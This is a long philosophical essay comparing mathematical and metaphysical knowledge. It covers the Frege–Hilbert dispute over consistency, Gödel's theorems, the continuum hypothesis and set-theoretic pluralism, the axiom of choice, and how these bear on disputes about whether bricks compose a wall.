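After Haselgrove disproved Pólya's conjecture in 1958, a mathematician who still believed it had to find a mistake in the disproof or change her mind. Since 1960 she has also had a specific counterexample to check. A good philosophical argument can persuade many philosophers, but the defenders of "always" and "never" have examined each other's arguments many times and still have no agreed procedure for deciding whether either side has established its answer.

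## Is it enough for a mathematical theory to be consistent?

Mathematicians can agree on what follows from given axioms without agreeing on which axioms to start from. The coherence claim assumes that any coherent set of axioms is acceptable in mathematics. At the end of the nineteenth century, two founders of modern logic argued about whether consistency, the first part of coherence, is enough to make axioms true.

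### Hilbert and Frege

In 1899 the German mathematician David Hilbert published *Foundations of Geometry*, which contains new axioms for Euclid's geometry and a proof that they are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege wrote to him that axioms need no such proof. Frege took axioms to be truths about a definite subject, in this case space, and truths cannot contradict one another. Hilbert replied that he had always said "the exact reverse". If arbitrarily chosen axioms have no contradictory consequences, he wrote, then they are true and the things they define exist. He called this, for him, "the criterion of truth and existence" (quoted in Dean 2020, *On consistency and existence in mathematics*).

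Frege and Hilbert disagreed about what words like "point" and "line" mean in an axiom. Frege thought "point" refers to points, just as "Moon" refers to the Moon. Hilbert treated it as a placeholder. He told Frege to think of any system of things, such as "love, law, chimney-sweep", and said that if the axioms held for them, Pythagoras' theorem would too.

Hilbert's consistency proof depends on this freedom. He read "point" as "pair of numbers" and "line" as "equation of the form ux + vy + w = 0", and he counted a point as lying on a line if its two numbers solve the equation. Every axiom then becomes a provable statement about numbers. For example, the axiom that exactly one line passes through any two points becomes the fact that any two different pairs of numbers solve exactly one such equation, if multiples of an equation count as the same line. If a contradiction followed from the axioms,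 the same steps, reread in this way, would lead to a contradiction about numbers. So Hilbert's geometry is consistent if the theory of these numbers is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, Frege objected that truths about numbers had little to do with whether the original claims about points were consistent.

Frege also denied that consistency guarantees existence. Suppose we know that the following three statements are consistent:

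1. A is an intelligent being.
2. A is omnipresent.
3. A is omnipotent.

He asked whether we could infer that an intelligent, omnipresent and omnipotent being exists. Hilbert never answered.

Thirty years later, in 1929, Kurt Gödel proved his completeness theorem, which partly vindicates Hilbert. It implies that every consistent set of axioms has a model, meaning a structure that satisfies them, provided that the axioms generalise only about things and not about all collections of things. Frege's three statements therefore have a model. For example, let A be the number 7, and read "is an intelligent being" as "is odd", "is omnipresent" as "is prime" and "is omnipotent" as "is less than 10". All three statements are then true, but this does not prove that God exists, because the theorem guarantees only that something satisfies the axioms when we are free to reinterpret their words. Frege wanted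 to know whether the axioms are true when their words keep their usual meanings.

### When consistency is enough

Euclid's parallel postulate is equivalent to the claim that, through any point not on a given line, there is exactly one line that never meets the given one. For two thousand years people tried to derive it from the other axioms. Reinterpreting "point" and "line" shows why they were bound to fail. Suppose "point" means a point inside a fixed circle, and "line" means either a diameter or an arc that meets the circle at right angles at both ends. With suitable readings of the other terms, all of Euclid's other axioms hold. But many arcs through a point just above the centre reach the edge without touching the horizontal diameter, so the parallel postulate is false in this interpretation.

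If someone had derived the parallel postulate from the other axioms, we could reread each line of the derivation as a statement about arcs and so prove something false. So no such derivation exists, assuming that ordinary geometry is consistent. Logicians call a statement independent of some axioms if it can be neither proved nor refuted from them. The parallel postulate is independent of Euclid's other axioms, and mathematicians now study geometries with exactly one parallel, none, or many.

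Mathematicians don't ask which of these geometries is correct, because they use the axioms to describe whatever satisfies them. The logician Solomon Feferman called such axioms structural. The three axioms for ≤ are structural too, so rock, paper, scissors was not evidence against them. Consistency is enough for structural axioms, although mathematicians also want them to be interesting.

Feferman contrasted structural axioms with foundational ones, which are about basic notions such as number and set. We already have something in mind when we talk about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so we can ask whether an axiom is correct about them. Axioms may change from one kind to the other. Frege still took geometry to be about space. Checking for contradictions isn't enough to find out which geometry fits physical space, and physicists did more than that when they adopted a curved one.

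### A consistent theory that is wrong about numbers

Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, includes the rules of addition and multiplication and the principle that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for one number, also holds for the next. In 1931 Gödel published two further theorems, which apply to this theory and many others. Roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal theory that contains a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

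A theory of numbers can express its own consistency because we can encode a formal proof as a number, much as a computer stores a text as a string of digits. Since checking a formal proof is mechanical, "n encodes a proof of 0 = 1" becomes an ordinary arithmetical statement about n. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" then becomes "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1".

Now add the opposite statement, that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, to the axioms:

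1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, one cannot derive its consistency from its axioms. This is the second of the two theorems.
2. Suppose that a contradiction followed from the enlarged set of axioms. Then the original axioms would refute the added statement, so they would imply that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
3. This is impossible by 1. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the enlarged theory is consistent as well.

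The enlarged theory implies that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof, so this claim is false. Even so, no contradiction can be derived from the theory. For any particular number, such as 5 or a trillion, we can calculate that it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, and the axioms are enough to prove this. So the theory implies that such a number exists, but also that it is not 0, not 1, not 2, and so on. To derive a contradiction from these statements, a proof would have to go through all the numbers one by one, and proofs are finite.

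By the completeness theorem, this theory has a model. The model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra objects larger than all of them, and one of these extra objects plays the role of the code for a proof of 0 = 1. So Hilbert could say that the theory is true of something. But people who wonder whether arithmetic is consistent want to know whether anybody could ever write down such a proof, and the extra object doesn't encode a proof of that kind.

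Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, uses this example to argue that consistency is too weak a standard for arithmetic. He prefers the extension that adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic, partly because it is stronger and fits into the sequence of theories that mathematicians use. He admits that calling the other extension false assumes that we mean the ordinary numbers. Someone who denies that any numbers are privileged in this way can accept every consistent theory without contradicting himself, but Cheng thinks this person cannot tell a fruitful theory from a pathological one.

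A more serious problem is that anyone who accepts all and only the consistent theories already relies on the ordinary natural numbers to say which theories those are. A theory is consistent if no proof from it ends in a contradiction, and a proof has an ordinary finite number of lines.

Cheng also points out that, contrary to a common mistake, the consistency of Peano arithmetic does not guarantee that we can safely add the statement that it is consistent. Consistency alone does not rule out that Peano arithmetic, like the strange theory, wrongly implies its own inconsistency. To rule this out, we must also assume that Peano arithmetic never implies that some number has a property we can check by calculation while also implying, for each individual number, that it lacks that property. Almost everyone does assume this, because almost everyone believes that the axioms are true of the numbers.

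### Can a theory vouch for itself?

Gödel's second theorem also makes consistency harder to establish than the coherence claim suggests. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory can prove everything, including its own consistency. The more serious loss is that we can't use a weaker theory we trust to prove that a stronger theory containing it is consistent. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but he had to use a principle that goes beyond it.

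In *Realism Without Parochialism*, Bricker (1992) agrees with Hilbert that every coherent mathematical theory is true, but he concedes that this "does nothing to provide a foundation". He says we have no general method for showing that a theory is consistent without assuming the consistency of a stronger one. Dean thinks Frege was right about this part of the dispute. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every set of axioms, whether it is consistent, and Dean argues that there is a precise sense in which the problem is as hard as it could be. He thinks Hilbert was right about the other part, because once we know that axioms are consistent, showing that they have a model is as easy as it could be.

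In practice, mathematicians trust arithmetic partly because nobody has found a contradiction in it and partly for Frege's reason, that its axioms seem true. The second reason can mislead. Frege thought the axioms on which he had tried to base arithmetic were true, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

### The continuum hypothesis

Nearly everyone agrees about which extension of Peano arithmetic is wrong, but people disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis is true. The continuum hypothesis is the most famous independent statement in set theory, the theory of collections in which one can reconstruct almost all of mathematics.

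Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example, because we can pair each n with 2n. In the 1870s Georg Cantor proved that we can't pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line. So there are more real numbers, although both collections are infinite. Cantor conjectured that no collection has a size between these two. This is the continuum hypothesis, and Hilbert put it first on his list of open problems in 1900.

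The standard axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis. Gödel showed in the 1930s that any universe of sets that satisfies the axioms contains a universe made up of the sets that one can define step by step from earlier ones. The axioms and the continuum hypothesis both hold in this inner universe, so nobody can refute the hypothesis from the axioms. In 1963 the American mathematician Paul Cohen found a way to enlarge a universe by adding new real numbers. The axioms still hold, but there are now so many real numbers that the continuum hypothesis fails, so nobody can prove it from the axioms either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent, since otherwise one could prove anything from them.

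In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) compares the continuum hypothesis to a light switch, because we can enlarge any universe of sets to one in which the hypothesis is true and to another in which it is false.

### One universe of sets or many?

Hamkins concludes that there are many universes of sets, all of them real, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. He thinks set theory is going through what geometry went through in the nineteenth century. Mathematicians first regarded the new geometries, modeled by arcs in a circle, as mere simulations inside Euclid's geometry, and later accepted them as equally real. He says the continuum hypothesis is no longer an open question, because we know in great detail how to make it true and how to make it false.

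He also predicts that nobody will settle it the way set theorists once hoped to, by finding an obviously true principle that implies either the hypothesis or its denial. Suppose a new principle implied that the hypothesis is false. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where it is true, and those universes seem to them perfectly good universes of sets. So they would stop finding the principle obvious once they learned what it implied.

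Other pluralists start from the problem of how we could know anything about sets, which we cannot see or touch. If there is just one universe of sets, it seems lucky that our axioms describe it correctly. If there are so many mathematical structures that every consistent theory describes one of them, we only have to avoid contradictions to be right about something. The philosopher Mark Balaguer developed a view of this kind, and according to *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023) he argues that a version of pluralism follows whether or not one believes in mathematical objects. Clarke-Doane also holds that mathematical facts might be so plentiful that our knowledge of them is no mystery.

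People who believe in a single universe of sets answer that independence is a fact about our axioms. If the axioms don't settle a question, we may just not have found enough of them. Cheng argues similarly that when we can't decide between two extensions of a theory, we should suspend judgement, not conclude that both are right. Some set theorists have proposed new axioms that would decide the continuum hypothesis, but there is no general agreement on them yet.

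Donald Martin, an American set theorist, has argued that there can be only one universe of sets. As Hamkins summarises it, the argument goes roughly like this. Suppose you and I each have a concept of set, and each of us claims to include all sets. We each build our universe in stages, and at each stage we add every collection of the things we already have. If our universes agree up to some stage, they agree at the next one, because we both add every collection. So they agree at every stage and are the same universe.

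Hamkins replies that the comparison only makes sense if there is a shared background in which your collections and mine appear side by side, and that a pluralist has no reason to accept this. The reply is consistent, but it also weakens the case that the whole numbers form a unique structure, because the standard proof refers to every collection of numbers and so depends on what collections there are. Hamkins accepts this and expects us to become less confident that the whole numbers are unique. Cheng quotes the set theorist Peter Koellner, who wrote that most people would find pluralism about arithmetic "simply untenable".

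I think pluralists should be reluctant to go this far, since they need facts about the ordinary numbers to say which theories are consistent. But it may be hard to limit pluralism to sets. Cheng discusses work by Harvey Friedman, who found statements about whole numbers that one can prove only by using axioms about extremely large infinite sets. Anyone who believes that such statements are simply true or false has to explain how we could find out which without taking a side on those axioms.

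Pluralism is also easier to accept when nothing outside set theory depends on the choice of axioms. But in *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory*, Clarke-Doane (2025) defines an energy function whose shape depends on a question that the standard axioms leave open. If all sets belong to Gödel's smaller universe, the energy is lowest at two points, and if certain very large infinite sets exist, it is lowest at only one. Someone who wanted to know where such a system would settle could not accept the answer that each set theory is true of its own universe. Clarke-Doane made up the example and does not claim that any real system behaves like this.

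### Back to the wall

The question about the garden wall is like the question about where that system settles. Imagine a world with three particles, a, b and c. On the "never" answer, these are the only things that exist. On the "always" answer there are seven things, because ab, ac, bc and abc also exist. On one version of the "sometimes" answer there are four, because a and b together meet the condition for making up a further thing and no other combination does. We can go through a short list to check that the three axioms for parts and wholes hold in each case. So all three answers are consistent, and it is much easier to be sure of this than of the consistency of arithmetic.

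The bricks in the garden can't be a model of all three answers at once if "part" and "thing" keep their meanings. A pluralist could still treat all three as structural axioms, but metaphysicians who want to know which answer is true of the bricks need a standard that not all three meet. If consistency were enough, a theory on which things make up a further thing only on Tuesdays would also pass.

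Coherence requires a theory's claims to support one another, as well as to be consistent. This rules out some arbitrary theories, but it doesn't obviously favour "always" over "never", since both are simple and uniform.

Bricker extends pluralism to metaphysics and holds that every coherent metaphysical theory is true of some part of reality. He thinks that if Frege's three statements are coherent, there is an omnipotent being somewhere, but in a part of reality that has no connection with ours. For the physical world around us, he requires evidence of causes and effects before he believes in a new kind of thing. So even on this generous view, the coherence of a theory would not show that it is true of our part of reality.

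Bricker doesn't count all the theories of composition as coherent, either. By "coherent" he means consistent with a framework of basic principles, and his framework includes the "always" answer. He grants that denying this answer is logically consistent in the usual sense, but he still counts the denial as incoherent. Someone who believes the "never" answer could put it into her own framework and exclude Bricker's view in the same way. In a 2018 postscript, Bricker says that justifying the framework's principles is urgent, but he sets the task aside.

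### Carnap's answer

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist of the Vienna Circle, thought that there was nothing to justify. In his 1950 essay *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, he distinguished between questions within a framework and questions about the framework as a whole. A framework is a way of speaking, together with rules for settling questions in it. Once we have adopted the framework of numbers, we can ask whether there is a prime number greater than 100, and the answer is yes, because 101 is prime. But if a philosopher asks, outside the framework, whether there are really any numbers, Carnap thought that there was nothing for her to find out. In his view, we can only decide whether to talk about numbers, and we should decide based on how useful it is.

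Applied to composition, this means that we can speak a language in which particles make up walls or one in which there are only particles arranged like a wall. The first is much more convenient for builders, but neither is more correct, just as it isn't more correct to measure the wall in metres than in feet. Clarke-Doane thinks that pluralism supports Carnap's practical attitude, but he also thinks that there really are facts for each framework to describe. Bricker similarly calls choosing between coherent theories "a decision what to talk about".

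But Bricker also describes a difficulty for anyone who treats the choice of basic principles as practical. If we choose our framework because it is useful, there must be other frameworks we could have chosen. To describe and compare them, we need a further framework with its own principles. If we chose those because they are useful too, the same problem arises again, and so on without end.

Gödel worked on a related objection to Carnap in the 1950s. If the rules of a framework are conventions that we are free to adopt, they must not imply anything false about what we will observe. Inconsistent rules imply everything, including that it is raining when it isn't. So we have to know that the rules are consistent before we can call them mere conventions. By Gödel's second theorem, proving the consistency of a framework with enough arithmetic in it takes mathematics that goes beyond the framework,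 and if we treat that mathematics as a convention too, the same question arises about it.

Carnap's defenders can reply that we don't need a guarantee of consistency in advance. We can adopt a framework and change it if we find a contradiction, as logicians did after Russell wrote to Frege. This is sensible advice, but anyone who gives it accepts that whether we will find a contradiction does not depend on what we find useful, so at least one question about frameworks is not a practical one.

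The objection threatens Carnap's view of the wall much less. We can see that the theories of composition are consistent by looking at three particles, so we need hardly any mathematics to compare them. If the "always" and "never" theorists disagree only about how to speak, Carnap has dissolved their dispute. Most of them would deny that they disagree only about this. They would say that convenience is a reason to keep talking about walls, but that they were asking whether walls exist.

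## Are philosophical principles supported in the way mathematical axioms are?

Consistency can't show that a principle about composition is true, so its defenders usually look for support in judgements about particular cases, such as the judgement that there is a wall in the garden. In 1907 Bertrand Russell denied that mathematicians have better support in axioms that are obvious by themselves. He thought that they also choose axioms by reasoning backwards, from consequences they already believe to principles that yield them.

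### Believing axioms for their consequences

Russell was then working with Alfred North Whitehead on *Principia Mathematica*, in which they tried to derive mathematics from logic. Their proof that 1 + 1 = 2 comes only after several hundred pages. Patton (2017), in *Russell's Method of Analysis and the Axioms of Mathematics*, quotes a talk in which Russell admitted that it seems absurd to prove that 2 + 2 = 4 from logical principles far less obvious than the result. He explained that the proof gives us a reason to believe the principles, because they lead to a truth we already knew, rather than making us surer of the result.

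Physicists similarly believe Newton's law of gravitation because it implies the motions they observe. Russell extended the analogy to laws that are only roughly true. According to Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. Since this is only approximately true, a good theory of gases has to imply that the law is nearly but not exactly right. Russell thought that Frege's axioms, which he had shown to be contradictory, were a first approximation of this kind.

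In *Principia*, Whitehead and Russell set out when its consequences support an axiom:

1. Many nearly certain statements follow from it.
2. We know of no equally plausible way for those statements to be true if the axiom is false.
3. Nothing that is probably false follows from it.

Kurt Gödel endorsed Russell's comparison with physics in 1944. He also wrote that we have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". The mathematician Avner Ash and the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane doubt that many axioms do this. In *Intuition and Observation*, they give the example of the axiom of foundation, which implies that no set is a member of itself. Many set theorists consider self-membered sets pathological, but others find them natural, and researchers in linguistics and computer science use them.

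Ash and Clarke-Doane think that Russell's procedure is what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a name that comes from John Rawls's work on justice. One starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for general principles that systematise them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, one revises whichever seems less secure, continuing until the principles and judgements fit together.

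### The axiom of choice

Suppose we have infinitely many pairs of shoes and want to pick one shoe from each pair. The rule "take the left shoe" will do. If we have infinitely many pairs of socks instead, and the socks in each pair are exactly alike, there is no such rule. The axiom of choice implies that some set still contains exactly one sock from each pair. The axiom is that, for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, some set contains exactly one member of each.

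Mathematicians relied on the axiom of choice before anyone stated it. Whitehead thought he had proved a version of it, until Russell noticed in the summer of 1904 that an earlier step already assumed it. Zermelo used it openly the same year, causing an uproar. Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, points out that some of its harshest critics, the French analysts Baire, Borel and Lebesgue, had used it themselves without realising.

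Several very plausible results depend on the axiom:

- If we multiply infinitely many sizes of sets, none of which is zero, the product isn't zero. Russell came across the axiom while working on such products.
- Suppose that there is a first set, a second set, a third set and so on, and that we can arrange the members of each set in a list. Then we can arrange all the members of all the sets in one list. Without the axiom, we might be unable to pick one list for each set.
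- Any two sets are either the same size or one of them is larger.

But the axiom of choice also has some very strange consequences. Zermelo used it to prove that we can put the real numbers in an order in which every non-empty collection of them has a first member. The usual order isn't like this, because there is no smallest number greater than zero. The standard axioms leave open whether such an order can be defined. Stranger still, Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved in 1924 that one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces (five are enough) and turn and slide them to form two solid balls, each as big as the original.

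This looks like a result that is probably false, so by Russell's third condition it counts against the axiom. Most mathematicians revised a judgement instead:

1. Suppose that each of the five pieces has a volume.
2. Moving a piece doesn't change its volume.
3. So the five volumes add up to the volume of one ball before the move and to the volume of two balls after it.
4. This is impossible, so at least one piece has no volume, not even a volume of zero.

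The judgement that every part of a ball has a volume seems right for parts we could cut out with a knife, but Banach and Tarski's result persuaded mathematicians that it is wrong for arbitrary sets of points. Nobody could cut the pieces in their result out of a real ball, since each is a scattering of infinitely many separate points.

One could also give up the axiom of choice. In 1962 Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus suggested an alternative, the axiom of determinacy. According to this axiom, one player always has a winning strategy in any endless game where two players take turns naming whole numbers and a rule fixed in advance determines which infinite sequences win for the first player. It implies that every set of points in a ball has a volume, so Banach and Tarski's construction is impossible. It contradicts the axiom of choice, and Maddy reports in *Believing the Axioms. II* (1988)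 that Mycielski and Steinhaus proposed it only for a part of the universe of sets. It has strange consequences too. If real numbers are grouped so that two are in the same group exactly when their difference is a fraction, the axiom of determinacy implies that there are more groups than numbers, even though each number belongs to only one group.

Most mathematicians came to accept the axiom of choice because of how much they could prove with it. Zermelo defended it in 1908 by listing seven theorems that he thought nobody could prove without it. The Dutch mathematician B. L. van der Waerden used it in his influential 1930 algebra textbook, then dropped it from the 1937 edition after Dutch colleagues persuaded him to. This removed so much algebra that other algebraists protested, and he restored it in 1950.

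Philosophers can treat the "always" answer about composition in the same way. It implies that there is a wall in the garden, which most people believe, and that one of the bricks and the Moon make up an object, which most people find absurd. Defenders can explain the absurdity away, much as mathematicians explained away the shock of Banach and Tarski's result. They can say that we ignore such objects because we have no use for them, and that our reluctance to count them is no sign that they don't exist. But the answer does badly on Russell's second condition. Someone who rejects "always" can still believe in the wall, because many versions of the "sometimes" answer also imply that it exists, whereas algebraists who rejected the axiom of choice had no equally good way to recover what they had lost.

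### How set theorists argue for axioms

Maddy surveyed the arguments set theorists have given for each of their axioms. She calls an argument intrinsic if it appeals to the obviousness of the axiom or to the idea of a set, and extrinsic if it appeals to the axiom's consequences. She wanted to correct the impression that the standard axioms are obvious while proposals for new ones are speculative. The axiom of infinity, for example, says that an infinite set exists. Maddy calls this a "bold and revolutionary hypothesis" of Cantor's, which seems natural today only because he took a chance on it and succeeded.

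According to the axiom of replacement, roughly, if we replace each member of a set with something else, the results also form a set. The logician George Boolos thought the reason to adopt it was that it has "many desirable consequences and (apparently) no undesirable ones". Donald Martin later used it to prove that one player has a winning strategy in every game with a certain fairly simple kind of rule, a result that Harvey Friedman had already shown could not be proved without the axiom.

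Set theorists have argued over new axioms in the same ways. One proposal is that the only sets are those in Gödel's smaller universe, which would make the continuum hypothesis true. In 1938 Gödel called this "a natural completion of the axioms of set theory", but by 1944 he had turned against it. The set theorists Maddy studied also reject it, partly because they think there should be as many sets as possible, and partly because it implies that one of Zermelo's strange orders of the real numbers has a fairly simple definition, which they find implausible. Others, such as Ronald Jensen and Keith Devlin, have been much more sympathetic to it.

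It isn't always clear whether someone is giving intrinsic or extrinsic support for an axiom. Zermelo, for example, argued that the axiom of choice must be self-evident because mathematicians had used it so widely and successfully. In *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, Barton, Ternullo and Venturi argue that the usual distinction between the two is neither precise nor clearly drawn.

### Baron's argument about security

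Baron uses disputes of this sort to defend his view that metaphysical knowledge is as secure as mathematical knowledge. Since metaphysicians can also deduce theorems from axioms, he thinks that proof makes mathematics more secure only if its axioms are beyond doubt. By Frege's standard, a statement is self-evident if grasping it clearly is enough for us to recognise that it is true. Baron concedes that the principles of metaphysics don't meet this standard, since people who fully understand them reject them.

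But he thinks the axioms of mathematics don't meet this standard either. He relies on Clarke-Doane, who claims that in every area of mathematics, including arithmetic, some people believe in mathematical truth but deny some of the core claims. Clarke-Doane argues that mathematicians disagree too much even for weaker standards, which count a statement as self-evident if everybody accepts it, if most people do, or if most people find it plausible.

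Baron also notes that Maddy's set theorists weigh the elegance, usefulness and explanatory power of an axiom, just as metaphysicians weigh the costs and benefits of a theory. Maclaurin and Dyke criticise metaphysicians for this. If they are right, Baron says, pure mathematics is in trouble as well. (It is a further question whether such features make a theory more likely to be true.)

Baron has shown that mathematicians' starting points are open to doubt, but not that they are as doubtful as those of metaphysicians. Almost any statement has someone who denies it, and it matters a great deal how many people do and why. Most mathematicians accept the axiom of infinity, whereas each answer about composition has many able opponents.

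### Shared observations and disputed intuitions

Ash and Clarke-Doane accept that scientists choose laws to systematise observations and that mathematicians choose axioms to systematise intuitions, which are judgements that something seems true, made without inference or observation. But scientists largely agree about what they observe, even when they disagree about the laws. For example, some physicists think that galaxies contain a lot of invisible dark matter, while others think that dark matter does not exist and that we need a new law of gravity. Both groups agree about what the telescopes show.

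According to Ash and Clarke-Doane, people who study the foundations of mathematics have no comparable common ground. Edward Nelson, a distinguished mathematician, doubted the principle of induction, one of the usual axioms of arithmetic. Doron Zeilberger denies that every whole number has a next one. Boolos doubted that a certain enormous infinite number exists, although the standard axioms imply that it does. Friedman says he has no direct intuition about the complicated sets of real numbers that other set theorists argue about.

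Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that the intuitions of Nelson and Zeilberger can't be dismissed as the equivalent of faulty eyesight, even though the two are in a tiny minority. A colour-blind scientist knows that she is colour-blind and doesn't accuse her colleagues of hallucinating colours, while a mathematician with unusual intuitions sees no reason to distrust them. Ash and Clarke-Doane add that majorities mean little here, because we have reason to expect that people can usually see what is in front of them, but no similar reason to expect that true intuitions about sets would be popular. Most mathematicians accept the axiom of choice because they learned it as students.

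Another objection is that physicists also argue about foundations. Sean Carroll describes a workshop where the physicist Max Tegmark polled experts on how to interpret quantum mechanics. The Copenhagen interpretation got thirteen votes, many-worlds got eight, other views got nine, and eighteen people chose "none of the above" or were undecided. Ash and Clarke-Doane reply that these physicists agree about the results of the experiments and argue only about what explains them. They conclude that mathematics, considered as a set of claims about what is true, is closer to philosophy than to science.

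This seems right about the theory of infinite sets but less convincing about mathematics as a whole, because Russell's data were truths like 2 + 2 = 4. Nelson and Zeilberger would have agreed with everyone else that 41 × 41 is 1681. Ash and Clarke-Doane mention one philosopher, Mark Balaguer, who has written that even "4 is even" isn't true, but that is because he thinks there are no numbers, and he would do the same sums as the rest of us. The shared data of mathematics may be narrower than those of physics, but they include every calculation that anyone can carry out.

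### The reliability problem

Even if a mathematician's beliefs are justified, we can still ask why they should tend to be true. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a version of this question in 1973, and Hartry Field sharpened it in the 1980s. Ash and Clarke-Doane illustrate it with the belief that there is a piece of paper on the table. Light bounces off the paper into our eyes, and creatures whose eyes regularly misled them would have had fewer descendants, so it is no surprise that such beliefs are usually true. But numbers and sets don't reflect light or affect us in any other way. If our beliefs about them are mostly true, what explains this?

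Evolution may not explain how we came to be right about even simple arithmetic. Knowing that there were two lions nearby, one to the left and one to the right, helped our ancestors survive. But Clarke-Doane points out that one can state this fact without mentioning numbers, by saying that there is a lion on the left, a different lion on the right, and no others. It is much harder to see how being right about the number 2 would have helped our ancestors, if that number is something beyond such facts.

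Gödel's comparison with perception doesn't solve the problem, because he didn't say how the perception of sets works. Clarke-Doane thinks the problem is serious only to the extent that we could easily have had different beliefs. That makes it less pressing for 2 + 2 = 4 than for the axioms of set theory, where a lot seems to depend on who taught us. Paul Cohen, who proved that the continuum hypothesis is independent, said that people's attitudes to the foundations of mathematics seem to be greatly influenced by their training and environment.

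Metaphysicians face the same problem, even about composition. Bricks reflect light into our eyes, but we would see the same thing and believe in the wall just as firmly if the "never" answer were true. So how we came to believe in the wall doesn't explain why we would be right about it.

Mathematicians also have better responses when their axioms are questioned. A pluralist can say that we would have been right about something whichever consistent set theory we had chosen, and Field denies that mathematical theories have to be true at all. Pluralism doesn't help with the question of whether the wall exists. A metaphysician could copy Field and treat composition as a useful fiction, but she would then have given up trying to answer that question.

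Ash and Clarke-Doane are willing to extend pluralism to every subject we investigate from an armchair, including possibility, logic and ethics. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a table made from one block of wood could not have been made from another block. On their view, he is right in one sense of "could" and wrong in another, and the real question is which sense to use. They recognize that their own theory also comes from the armchair, and they leave open whether it is true in a way that its rivals are not. Baron can avoid most of the problem by claiming only that metaphysicians know what various models are like. This requires them to be reliable about what follows from what, but not about which model is correct.

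### What survives a dispute about axioms

Ash and Clarke-Doane admit that mathematicians agree in practice more than people in almost any other academic subject. They compare this to chess players' agreement about legal moves, which doesn't give the players a shared theory of the world. One possible exception is Shinichi Mochizuki's 2012 proof of a famous conjecture about whole numbers, which experts argued about for years. The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya told Ash and Clarke-Doane that even a machine-checked proof might not settle whether Mochizuki's original argument was correct, since the checked proof might not be the argument he had in mind.

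Nelson's career shows how strongly mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof works. In 2011 he announced a proof that the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent, a result most mathematicians thought almost impossible. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk found a mistake in it, and Nelson withdrew his claim within days. He still doubted the principle of induction, as he had for decades, but he and his critics had the same standard for whether a proof works.

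The comparison with chess also leaves out how many results stay the same when the axioms change. Laura Fontanella discusses a radical view, in *How to Choose New Axioms for Set Theory?*, that ordinary mathematics doesn't really need strong axioms like choice. Van der Waerden's experience suggests that this goes too far for algebra. But for statements about whole numbers, anyone who gives up the axiom of choice loses nothing. This follows from Gödel's work on his smaller universe, which also gave him a proof that the axiom of choice is consistent with the others, in 1935 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. The argument is short:

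1. Suppose that someone uses the axiom of choice to prove a statement about whole numbers.
2. Even if the axiom is false, it holds in Gödel's smaller universe, along with all the other axioms. So the statement is true there.
3. The smaller universe has the same whole numbers as the full one, with the same sums and products.
4. So the statement is true in the full universe as well, and we have proved it without assuming the axiom of choice.

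Disputes about the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis can't affect any theorem about whole numbers. For example, one of Lean's three standard axioms is a form of the axiom of choice, but a mathematician who rejects it can still accept Fermat's Last Theorem.

Baron also mentioned disputes about logic. Some mathematicians, called intuitionists, reject the law that every statement is either true or false. In 1933 Gödel found a simple translation of ordinary arithmetic into arithmetic without this law. It barely changes claims we can check by calculation, such as "every even number up to a trillion is the sum of two primes", or claims that all numbers pass such a check. So if the usual axioms of arithmetic imply a claim of either kind, intuitionists can accept it too. They lose other theorems, and someone with doubts as radical as Nelson's loses many more.

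### How far philosophers disagree

Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 philosophical questions. Of the 600 people who answered the question about the foundations of mathematics, 21% accepted or leaned towards structuralism, the view that mathematics describes structures and not particular objects. Another 15% favoured constructivism or intuitionism, 12% favoured logicism, the view that mathematics is a part of logic, and 6% favoured formalism, which treats mathematics as the manipulation of symbols according to rules (PhilPapers, *Foundations of mathematics*). Mathematicians can mostly ignore these differences when they prove theorems.

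The survey isn't a fair measure of how much philosophers agree, because its questions are about matters they are known to dispute. Philosophers do sometimes agree that a theory has failed. David Lewis tried to explain causes in terms of what would have happened without them. Suppose Suzy's stone breaks a bottle that Billy's stone would otherwise have broken a moment later. Nearly everyone judges that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her throw. Baron says philosophers widely regard Lewis's theory as a failure because of its many counterexamples. The judgement about Suzy is at least as widely shared as most intuitions about infinite sets.

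Agreement is harder to find when philosophers argue for a principle. Here is a well-known argument about the Evening Star and the Morning Star, which are both the planet Venus:

1. The Evening Star is necessarily the same thing as the Evening Star.
2. The Evening Star is the Morning Star.
3. Whatever is true of a thing is true of it under any name.
4. So the Evening Star is necessarily the same thing as the Morning Star.

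The philosopher Allan Gibbard held that a statue and its clay can be one thing although they might have been two, so he had to reject line 3 for sentences about what is necessary. Other philosophers consider line 3 beyond question. A logician can write one set of rules that allows the step to line 4 and another that doesn't, and nobody will dispute what follows from either set. The dispute is about which rules fit what we mean by "necessarily", and whether we mean a single thing by it.

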